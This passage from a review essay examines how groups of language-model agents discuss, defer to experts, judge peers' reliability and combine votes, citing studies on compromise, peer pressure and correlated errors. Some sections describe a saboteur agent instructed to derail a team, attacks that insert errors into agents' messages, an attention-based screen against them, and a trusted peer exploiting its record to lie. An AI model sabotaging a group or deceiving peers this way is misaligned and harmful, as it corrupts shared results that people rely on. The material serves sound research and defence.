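Before the program commits to a request, it also tries every alternative from the same point in the conversation and scores the results. It replaces its choice if that choice scores too far below the best alternative. Babu and colleagues use earlier discussions to set the limit on this shortfall, so that the program's proposals stay within it with a chosen probability. They prove this with conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting such limits, assuming that new discussions resemble the earlier ones. However, the score measures how the discussion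 is going, for instance how much the agents disagree, and not whether they are right, so the guarantee doesn't cover the correctness of the final answer.

This step takes a lot of computation and seems to add little accuracy. With four agents and four possible requests, the program needs four trial messages and 16 reports of probabilities for each message the group keeps. In a separate set of runs without the step, the rule-based version still averaged about 82% on the same 12 models.

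It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting to the conversation. All four requests ask for evidence, and most ask which option it supports or rules out. Ordinary discussion includes no such request. Li and colleagues tested a fixed procedure that also asks for facts, and it achieved much of the same improvement without adapting. When Babu and colleagues kept the requests the same but rotated the speakers, the immediate effect on the discussion was nearly as good as with their own way of choosing the speaker.

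The method carries over to new problems to some extent. A version trained on five tasks to choose requests averaged 73% on the other 60, compared with 77% for one trained on all of them. On a second set of tasks, about group travel, the best version averaged 67% and ordinary discussion averaged 50%. Agents with all the facts got only 37% on those tasks, so the tasks test more than pooling facts.

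### Teams that know who the expert is

After the best-informed agent has spoken, the group still has to recognise its expertise and give its view enough weight. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tried to separate these two steps. They ran teams of four agents, including one expert, and in some runs told the whole team which agent was the expert. If this improves the result, the team had been failing to identify the expert. If the team still does worse than the expert would alone, it isn't giving the expert's view enough weight.

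Each agent first answered alone and then told the others its answer. After four rounds of discussion in random speaking order, the agents answered again separately and the majority decided.

One group of tasks came from research on human teams. In two of them, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. Pappu and colleagues made one agent an expert by giving it the official reasoning about each item. The third task is a hidden profile, in which the team ranks four candidates for student president and only the expert has the private facts. The researchers scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item or candidate was from its correct position, so lower is better. A random order would score about 75 on the survival tasks and 5 on the election.

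| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference on the two survival tasks. The teams' errors were still about 10 places larger than the expert's. Noise from discussion can't be the only cause, because teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone.

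On the election task, naming the expert closed a little under half the gap. When each agent instead had the private facts about one candidate, and the team knew who had which, the teams came close to the expert's result. So the teams could use information about who knows what, at least when each agent's facts were about a different candidate and there was nothing to average. Without a named expert, the teams scored worse on this task than a random order would have, which shows how strongly the shared facts misled them.

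These agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both cheap models from 2024. Newer ones may defer more readily.

### Splitting the difference

Every agent's prompt included instructions to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid "compromising or averaging", but the teams still compromised. In one Moon discussion, a non-expert wanted the portable heater in 7th place. The expert refused to move it up because the team would be on the lit side of the Moon and the spacesuits already managed temperature. Another agent said the expert had raised valid points, then proposed 8th place.

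Taking an average is sensible when everyone's judgement is about equally good. It goes badly wrong when one member knows much more. Suppose an item belongs in 12th place, the expert puts it there, and everyone else puts it 4th. In a team of $n$ agents that gives each view equal weight, the item ends up

$$8\times\frac{n-1}{n}$$

places from where it belongs. That is four places in a team of two, six in a team of four and seven in a team of eight.

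Pappu and colleagues found the same tendency when they varied team size. Larger teams fell further behind the expert on all three tasks, whether or not they knew who the expert was, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.59. Each team had only one expert, so every added agent was a non-expert. The result may not hold for teams that grow by adding experts.

The researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label what agents did in about 30 conversations per task. On the Moon and election tasks, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the team's gap to the expert) or when the expert gave way, and better when non-experts deferred more. The yacht task showed no significant pattern. These correlations don't establish that compromising caused the worse results. A team that starts further from the expert has more to argue about, so it may both propose more compromises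 and end with a larger error.

Prompts mattered more than the paper's main argument suggests. Pappu and colleagues ran an automatic search for better instructions on the Moon task, which found a prompt telling agents that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy. This prompt cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two-thirds of the gap to the expert's 13.6. But a developer who already knows who the expert is could skip the discussion and take the expert's answer.

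Pappu and colleagues agree with Zagzebski that the right response to a known expert is to defer. But even someone who weighs the expert's opinion instead of deferring to it should give it much more weight than these teams did.

It is not known why the agents compromise. Pappu and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and agreeable teaches them to look for a middle position, but this is a hypothesis, and they haven't compared models from before and after that training. Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is repetition. In a team of four, every agent's context contains three non-expert rankings and only one from the expert, and Hu and Qu found that repetition alone can pull some models towards an answer.

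Pappu and colleagues also contrast their teams with human teams, which they say reliably perform as well as a member everyone knows is the expert. They base this contrast on earlier studies of people and ran no human teams themselves.

### One saboteur

Giving each member limited weight helps when one of them is trying to do harm. In a separate test on the survival tasks, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly. Errors barely rose, whatever the team's size. The researchers suspect that averaging dilutes a saboteur's influence as it does an expert's. This is plausible, because to the other agents both look like one member whose ranking is far from everyone else's.

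The evidence for this is thin. Each condition had only three runs. No team included both an expert and a saboteur, so the test can't show whether any team could tell them apart. The saboteur was also rather obvious, because its ranking was the reverse of a good one and models have enough survival knowledge to recognize that oxygen shouldn't be last. A saboteur that moved only a few important items might have done more damage.

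### What the 41% shortfall measures

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Most of the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were stronger than those in the ranking tasks. Different models happened to be right on different questions, without the researchers planting an expert.

They measured what such a team could achieve with the at-least-one-correct ceiling, the accuracy a group would reach if it picked a right answer whenever any member had one. The paper's main finding is that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. Its conclusion states that this happens "even when told who the expert is", but the results table contradicts that claim.

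| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At-least-one-correct ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 14.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
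| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 61.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The 41.1% is the relative shortfall on Humanity's Last Exam, where the team scored 28.0% against a ceiling of 47.5% (19.5 / 47.5). That team did not know who the expert was. For teams that did know, the relative shortfall ranged from 3.7% to 24.2%. "Best member" is also misleading, because it means the best member on each question, chosen with hindsight. No single model reached the ceiling on any of the benchmarks.

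Teams that didn't know which member was the expert scored only 0.5 to 2 points below the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, MATH-500, three weaker models pulled the team about 10 points below it. On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the four, GPT-5 scored 29.0% alone and its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15.0%. A vote without discussion gave 14.0%, and discussion doubled that to 28.0%, so the weaker agents must often have switched to a better answer.

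Teams that were told which model was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so the 1.5-point margin on MATH-500 could easily be chance. More importantly, the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert. For each question they named a model that had answered correctly, or the model with the best overall score if none had. Naming the expert therefore comes close to telling the team which answer is right. These results don't show that a real team would beat its best model, because nobody has the answer key in real work.

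On Humanity's Last Exam, the teams scored 11.5 points lower than they would have if every agent had copied the named expert. The agents knew whose answer to copy, so the gap is a clean measure of their failure to defer.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that groups have more trouble using expertise than identifying it. The survival task results fit that conclusion. We can apply their method to the benchmarks by treating the gain from naming the expert as the loss from not identifying the expert, and the remaining gap to the ceiling as the loss from not deferring to them.

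| Benchmark | Lost by not identifying the expert | Lost by not deferring |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0 points | 5.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.0 points | 5.8 points |
| SimpleQA | 9.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0 points | 11.5 points |
| MATH-500 | 12.0 points | 4.0 points |

On three of the five, not knowing whom to believe hurt results more than not following them. One reason for the difference from the survival tasks may be that most of these questions have a single short answer. An agent ranking survival items can propose 8th place as a compromise between 7th and 13th, but an agent choosing between options B and D has no midpoint to propose.

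The ceiling includes lucky guesses as well as knowledge. If four agents guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, but the group could not identify the right guess even with good judgement. So part of the gap between a group's accuracy and the ceiling is due to luck rather than unused knowledge. The ceiling also applies only when a group chooses among its agents' initial answers. In a hidden profile, it can be close to zero before anyone speaks, and a group that pools its facts can score far above it. Du and colleagues' arithmetic example shows this on a small scale, with three agents that began with wrong answers reaching the right total after reading each other's work.

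## Learning whom to trust from past performance

The updating rule requires an estimate of the peer's accuracy, which an agent can make from the peer's record on earlier tasks.

### Turning a record into an estimate

If a peer has been right $s$ times in $n$ trials, a simple estimate of its accuracy is

$$\hat r=\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

An agent can estimate a peer's accuracy by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the peer's record. A peer with 8 right answers out of 10 gets 9/12, or 0.75, and a peer with one right answer out of one gets 2/3, or 0.67. This formula follows from Bayes' theorem if the agent starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

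The correction matters most when the record is short. The peer with one right answer has a raw score of 100%. If the agent used that score in the updating rule, the peer's next disagreement would reduce the agent's odds on its own answer to zero. With the corrected figures, an agent that is 70% sure of its answer to a yes/no question should switch if the 0.75 peer disagrees but keep its answer if the 0.67 peer does.

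Telling apart peers of similar ability also takes a long record. Suppose one peer is right 80% of the time and another 60%. After five questions, the weaker peer has the higher score 14% of the time, and the two are tied 21% of the time. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, each peer must answer about 150 questions before the expected gap between their scores reaches two standard errors.

### When a record misleads

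A newcomer has no record, so the formula gives it a score of 0.5. On a yes/no question that is no better than chance, so the agent should ignore the newcomer's answer. The agent can do better if it knows how similar models perform. If they are usually right about 80% of the time, it could start the newcomer with eight imaginary successes and two failures. The newcomer would then begin at 0.8 and still have a score of 0.62 after three mistakes in a row.

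Skill also differs by subject. The peer with 8 right out of 10 might have got all eight history questions right and both chemistry questions wrong. The estimates of its accuracy should then be 0.9 for history and 0.25 for chemistry. But splitting the record by subject leaves fewer trials for each estimate.

Developers can replace the model behind an agent's name, and the old results then describe a different agent. A peer that can't tell when this has happened could give recent results more weight, but it would then also discount good older evidence about agents that haven't changed.

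In many tasks, an agent never learns whether an answer was right. It might then judge peers by how often they agree with it, which can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the agent is right on 60% of yes/no questions. An independent peer that is right on 90% will agree with it only 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), while an exact copy of the agent will always agree but provide no new information.

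Finally, someone can exploit a good record. A peer with 18 right answers out of 18 has an estimated reliability of 0.95. If it then lies about something important, the estimate falls only to 0.90. An honest peer can produce the same pattern if its first 18 tasks were easy and the next is hard. Success on routine work is therefore weak evidence that an important report is correct, and the agent may still need to check it.

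### Models that have a record and don't use it

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed two small models two peers' answers to five earlier questions and to the current one. One peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a reward. The models earned a reward for a correct final answer.

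They then changed the test in two ways. In one version, the peers swapped roles, so the one with the good record was wrong and the one with the bad record was right. In the other, both peers were wrong. The table shows accuracy when the peers also gave their reasoning, next to the accuracy of models that trained and answered without peers.

| Model and questions | One peer right, as in training | Roles swapped | Both peers wrong | No peers |
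|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, maths | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, maths | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, code | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, code | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% | 43.2% |

Swapping the roles made little difference, so the models can't have been relying much on the record. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models followed superficial cues in the current answers. The swap alone doesn't establish that, because a model that could check the reasoning would be right to ignore a misleading record. The test with two wrong peers gives stronger evidence, since all four results were lower than those of models with no peers. When the peers gave only answers, accuracy fell to between 5% and 14%.

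The training may have caused part of this collapse. On every training question, one of the two peers was right, so rejecting both was never the correct choice.

### Judging the peers before reading their answers

Epistemic Context Learning (ECL), the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, has two steps. The model first gets only the peers' past answers and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is. It then gets this summary, the new question and the peers' current answers, but no longer the full history. Because the model assesses the peers before it gets their current answers, a persuasive answer can't influence its assessment of the peer who gave it.

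Even without training, the split raised the two small models' accuracy in every comparison. On the coding questions, when peers gave only their answers, Qwen's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5%.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the first step with a separate reward. The model must end its summary by naming the most reliable peer, and it receives 1 for the right name and 0 otherwise. The second step is still rewarded for a correct answer. On maths questions with answers only, Qwen scored 73.0% with one step, 75.7% when both steps shared the reward for the final answer, and 81.1% with the separate reward for naming the peer. Adding that reward to the one-step version lowered its score to 62.2%. In that version, the model could see the current answers while it named a peer, and Zhou and colleagues found that it guessed from those answers instead of using the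 history.

The main tests used groups of four peers and again included five rounds of history. In the adversarial version, all four peers ran the same model. One justified the correct answer, while the other three argued for wrong ones. The table gives results on 90 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, with the peers' reasoning visible. The researchers trained the two Qwen models and used the others as they were.

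| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With ECL | With ECL, trusted peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

ECL clearly helped these models pick out a correct peer among wrong ones. Qwen 3-4B also did better with ECL than the much larger Qwen 3-30B did with peers but no history (81.1%). But the reliable peer was always right, so an agent that identified it and copied every answer would have scored 100%. The three wrong peers also didn't have to agree, and in the published example each picks a different option, so no wrong answer has a majority.

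A second version gave smaller gains. It used four different models as peers, with Gemini 3 Flash much stronger than the rest. Qwen 3-4B improved from 78.9% to 84.4%, close to what Gemini 3 Flash scores alone. GPT-5.2 went from 85.6% to 86.7%, a difference of one question. On 40 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash did worse with ECL than without any history (85.0% against 92.5%), perhaps because it could gain little from a copy of itself.

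The last column of the table shows that when the peer with the good record gave a wrong answer, every model except GPT-5-mini did worse than it would have done alone. On GPQA with answers only, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5% to 35.0%. Zhou and colleagues reasonably take these drops as proof that the models use the record, and they acknowledge the danger of relying on a peer that later fails or is compromised. ECL therefore improves a model's judgement of which peer to believe, but it also makes most models defer too much to that peer. GPT-5-mini lost much less, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it checks the trusted peer's answer against its own knowledge.

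The published example of a history doesn't mark which past answers were right, so the model has to work that out. On the exam questions, models named the most reliable peer 82% to 100% of the time. On the science questions, the larger models did so at least 85% of the time, but the two Qwen models did so only 40% to 53% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. An agent that is too weak to solve a kind of problem may also be unable to judge its peers' answers. Where someone has checked the past answers, telling the agent which were right would remove this difficulty.

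### A record of agreement

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built KAIROS, a benchmark that varies a peer's history and its current answer separately. They first recorded each model's answers to 3,000 questions and estimated its confidence in each. The model then answered the same questions alongside three to six scripted peers, with four earlier rounds of answers in its context.

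The peers had agreed with the model in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those rounds. Song and colleagues call this the trust level, but it measures the peers' agreement with the model rather than their accuracy. On the current question, each peer either supported or opposed the model's answer. If the model was right, an opposing peer gave either the most plausible or the least plausible wrong answer. If the model was wrong, an opposing peer gave either the right answer or another plausible wrong one.

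These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-14B before any extra training:

| Outcome | Peers never agreed before | Peers always agreed before |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a right answer against a plausible wrong one | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Keeps a right answer against an implausible wrong one | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Corrects a wrong answer when peers give the right one | 67.1% | 72.5% |

A history of agreement made the model more likely to go along with its peers, whether they were right or wrong. It accepted slightly more corrections but gave up many more right answers. After full agreement, an implausible wrong answer did as much damage as a plausible one, so the model was doing little checking of its own.

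Giving more weight to a peer that has often agreed with you can be sensible if you are usually right. In KAIROS it couldn't help, because the program chose each peer's current behaviour at random, regardless of the history. The benchmark therefore shows that past agreement influences a model, but not how well the model would use a history that did predict a peer's behaviour. Epistemic Context Learning has the opposite limitation, because the history in its normal tests is nearly always a good guide.

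Song and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their right answers. The share rose from 67% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 74% for the 14-billion one, and from 64% for the smaller Llama model to 68% for the larger. Before extra training, the Qwen models were better than the Llama models at both keeping right answers and using help. The abstract of the revised version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), describes larger models as more resilient. But the smallest models lost the least accuracy overall. Their accuracy fell by 6.3% in relative terms, compared with 12.2% for the 14-billion model. A weaker model can keep a smaller share of its right answers and still lose less accuracy, because it starts with fewer right answers to lose and more errors for its peers to correct.

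### What prompting and training changed

Song and colleagues tried two prompts similar to the ones in BenchForm. One encouraged the model to be confident and think critically about its peers' answers, and the other asked it to reflect and revise. The model's average accuracy when answering among peers was 51% without either prompt, about 52% with the first, and 48% with the second. Neither result shows a general improvement in telling good reports from bad ones.

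The effects varied a lot between models. On competition maths, reflection raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy among peers from 39% to 55% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 29% to 23%. The confidence prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy alone from 31% to 67%, but its accuracy among peers only from 39% to 44%. Song and colleagues define robustness as the relative change in accuracy when peers are added, so by this measure the prompt made the model much less robust, even though it improved accuracy in both settings.

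They also trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce correct answers that the researchers provide, and reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and earns a reward for good ones. The table averages accuracy over all questions and five models, using the reinforcement-learning setup with the best results.

| | Alone | With peers |
|---|---|---|
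| No extra training | 56% | 51% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53% | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66% | 61% |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly made the models more compliant. The share of right answers they kept fell by 16 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers they corrected rose by only 7 points. The smaller Llama model learned to accept help, correcting 94.5% of its wrong answers when a peer offered the right one, up from 44.1%. But the fine-tuned models got worse at resisting a plausible wrong answer.

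Reinforcement learning looks better. Models trained this way corrected a larger share of their errors, and the share of right answers they kept stayed within about a point of the untrained models' share. For Qwen2.5-14B facing plausible wrong answers from peers that had always agreed with it, both rates rose by about 3 points. Better judgement should improve both rates, but the models had also become much better at answering the questions themselves. In this training they were prompted to reason before answering, while the standard test prompt was for the answer only. Part of the gain may come from reasoning, which Hussain and Nielbo found can help a model both keep right answers and correct wrong ones when it is able to work out the answer.

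Song and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether reinforcement learning made the models less robust. In the abstract, they state that the best setup was less robust than the original models. In an appendix, they report that the relative loss of accuracy from having peers was slightly smaller after reinforcement learning, at 7.3% against 7.7%. In percentage points, the loss was about 5 both before and after training, though the trained models were more accurate among peers.

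Training with peers in the context made a clearer difference. On a set of difficult reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained without peers scored 83.5% alone and 65.3% with peers in the context. The same model trained with peers scored lower alone, at 76.7%, but much higher with peers, at 74.3%.

The choice of training questions mattered too. On the same reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 54.2% among peers when Song and colleagues trained it only on questions it had first answered wrongly, compared with 82.3% after training on the full set. A likely explanation is that the model never saw a case where keeping its first answer was right. Teaching an agent when to listen to its peers probably requires plenty of training cases where it shouldn't.

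### Screening messages by attention

The screening program built by He and colleagues first checks the message itself for factual error, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor language. It then checks the sender's record.

The scores come from attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly a language model draws on each earlier piece of text. A model computes many sets of these weights, called heads, in every layer. The program works as follows:

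1. A separate model, Llama 3.1-8B, reads the task, the earlier messages and the new one.
2. For each head, the program measures how much attention the end of the text pays to the message, and averages this over all layers.
3. Six simple statistical classifiers, one for each kind of defect, turn these averages into probabilities. He and colleagues trained them on a set of more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had exactly one defect.
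4. If the factual score falls in an uncertain range, the program asks Gemini 2.0 Flash to check the message with Google Search.

He and colleagues tested the program against four published attacks that insert errors or alter messages. It caught 77% to 90% of the malicious messages and flagged 7% to 10% of messages on questions that the group had answered correctly. They also tested two alternatives, measuring how improbable the text is under a language model and asking GPT-4o to rate it. These caught 43% to 68% of the malicious messages, with similar or lower rates of false alarms.

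In one test on physics questions, where every agent could write to every other, the group answered 74.5% of questions wrong when an attack inserted errors into agents' outputs. The screening program cut this to 49.1%. With no attack, the group was wrong on 39.6% of questions without the program and 42.6% with it. He and colleagues write that screening lowers accuracy by less than 2% when there is no attack, but error rose by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points in their results.

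Against these attacks, the program separates bad messages from good ones better than the alternatives, rather than just blocking more messages. It's less clear that it would catch honest mistakes. An agent that multiplies two numbers wrongly can still write a relevant and fluent message, which may attract a normal amount of attention. The main results also don't separate the contribution of the attention scores from that of the search tool. He and colleagues suggest that bad messages attract more attention partly because the model is dealing with a conflict. A correct message that contradicts everyone else might also attract more attention, and the experiments didn't test for that.

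The program also keeps a record for each agent. If it has flagged more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 questions, it removes the agent from the group. This caught every attacker and removed no innocent agents. It worked because the attackers sent bad messages almost constantly. If the program catches 85% of bad messages and wrongly flags 8% of good ones, an agent that sends bad messages half the time will have about 47% of its messages flagged, so it will stay in the group.

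## When agreement among agents is evidence

An agent with no record of its peers' accuracy can still see whether they agree with one another. How much their agreement should count depends on how accurate they are and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose an odd number $n$ of voters answer a yes/no question, and each is right with probability $p$. The theorem has two premises. Each voter is right more often than not, so $p$ is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

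$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the total rises towards 1 as the group grows if $p$ is above one half. When $p$ is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with 3 voters, 85% with 25, and about 98% with 101. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a version of this result for questions with more than two options. The right answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong answer, even if it isn't expected to get a majority. If each agent picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, a large enough group will almost always vote for the right one.

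With language models, these premises have to hold on each question separately. Repeated samples from the same model may be independent once the question is fixed, but the vote converges on the answer the model is most likely to give to that question. If that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

### Questions that mislead everyone

A small model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. On 85% of yes/no questions, each agent is right with probability 0.8. The other 15% are misleading, and each agent is right with probability 0.2. The agents answer separately, but the same questions are misleading for all of them.

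A single agent is right on 71% of questions (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2). A majority vote of five agents is right on 94.2% of the ordinary questions but only 5.8% of the misleading ones, or 81% overall. As the group grows, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary questions and zero on misleading ones, so its overall accuracy never exceeds 85%.

| | Agents misled by the same questions | Agents with independent errors |
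|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71% | 71% |
| Vote of 5 | 81% | 85% |
| Vote of 25 | 85% | 99% |
| Vote of a very large group | 85% | nearly 100% |
| Chance that the answer is right when 5 of 5 agree | 85% | 99% |

In this model, the correlation between one agent being right and another being right is only 0.22. Yet five independent agents do as well as an unlimited number of agents that tend to be misled by the same questions.

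The last row matters most for an agent that reads its peers' answers. In both groups, a three-to-two majority is right 71% of the time. A unanimous answer is right 99% of the time when the agents are independent, but only 85% of the time in the other group. A reader can't tell from the votes alone which kind of group produced them.

### How often models make the same mistake

Two models' errors can be related because the models miss the same questions or because they choose the same wrong answer when both miss one. On yes/no questions, two wrong answers always match, but with more options, the models can miss the same question and choose different wrong answers.

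Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both miss, instead of a third, that figure falls to 90%. If they also both miss 18% of all questions, instead of the 9% expected by chance, it falls to 84%.

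The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on a public leaderboard called Helm. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

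More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, that would rise to about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points.

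This may mean that better models are becoming alike. It may also reflect the questions that two strong models both miss, which are more likely to have one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, the models' shared "error" would be the right answer. Either way, choosing two accurate models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, mostly examined whether a model's agreement with itself predicts accuracy. Members of a graduate computer-science course drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family. In 77% of results on GPQA's science questions, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of results and was wrong in 36% of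 those cases. Agreement among copies of the larger model was therefore more common but less informative.

Some of this agreement depended on the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, gpt-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56% of questions. Shuffling the options separately for each agent could prevent some of these false agreements.

Ding also compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. This was an exploratory check, and the numbers are small:

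| Claude model | Questions both it and gpt-4.1 missed | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures allow for each model's preference for certain option letters. The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and the answer key may be wrong for at least one of those.

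Agreement can still help us decide where to spend effort, even if we don't assume that the consensus is right. In a simulation on his samples, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus had formed, which used 60% fewer samples with no increase in error.

### What happens when many models vote

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

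Whether voting helps depends on the comparison, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote scored roughly 10 points higher, beating 11 of them. It lost to the other four, which were much better than the rest. Fifteen voters with that average accuracy and independent errors would have been right about 98% of the time even on yes/no questions, so shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy a lot. The vote was a better choice than a model picked at random, but a worse one than the best model for anyone who already knew which model that was.

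At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the group collectively knows the answer. But that figure includes lucky guesses, and 15 agents choosing at random among four options would reach 98.7%. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. Several referred to documents that the models hadn't received, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

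In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested larger groups. They took 25 answers per question from each of five open-weight models and tried five ways of combining the 125 votes. Each question had two possible answers and was factual, common-sense, expert-level or about future events. No method consistently beat a single answer, and every method was close to chance on questions about future events.

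The results are less decisive than the title suggests. Each set had at most 100 questions, so the margins of error are often 8 to 10 points either way and could hide a useful gain. On the factual questions, a vote among 25 samples from one model changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.9 points. The expert-level set had only 35 yes/no questions, all from Humanity's Last Exam, and individual models were right on 10% to 28% of them, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had answered wrongly, and yes/no questions chosen that way will largely be misleading ones. The results on this set are therefore a good reason to be wary of votes, but a poor guide to how often votes go wrong.

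Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was right, but pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with correlations of up to 0.35. So models can agree without sharing any knowledge or misconception about a topic. A shared preference for certain letters will probably matter less when models have some idea of the answer.

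Wrong answers also coincided on competition maths problems that weren't multiple choice. When a model's most frequent answer to a problem was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong responses on the MATH problem set and 20% to 63% on the AIME set.

A majority vote can raise accuracy a great deal without checking any of the answers. On arithmetic, Choi and colleagues found that one Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 81.4% and a vote of five scored 99.0%. A likely reason is that calculation errors lead to many different wrong numbers, while correct calculations all lead to the same one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that combining answers works in maths because a program can check the candidates, not because agreement is a sign of truth, but that can't be the whole explanation if voting helps without such a check.

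*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives further evidence that agreement can be useful. In its test, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 answers to each question, and agreement among different models decided which to keep. This did better than keeping Qwen's own most common answer on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points. The paper attributes the gain to errors that were less correlated across models. Although models have been found to share many mistakes, a second model can still add useful evidence as long as some of its errors are different.

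### How discussion removes independence

Even agents that start with independent evidence can lose their independence by talking. Economists call one version of this an information cascade. Suppose each agent has private evidence that points to the right answer to a yes/no question 70% of the time. The agents speak in turn, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. An agent follows its own evidence if the evidence for yes and no is balanced.

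1. Agent 1 has only its own evidence, which points to yes, so it says yes.
2. Agent 2's evidence also points to yes, so it says yes.
3. Agent 3's evidence points to no. Under the updating rule, two reports of yes outweigh it and leave the agent 70% confident in yes, so it says yes.
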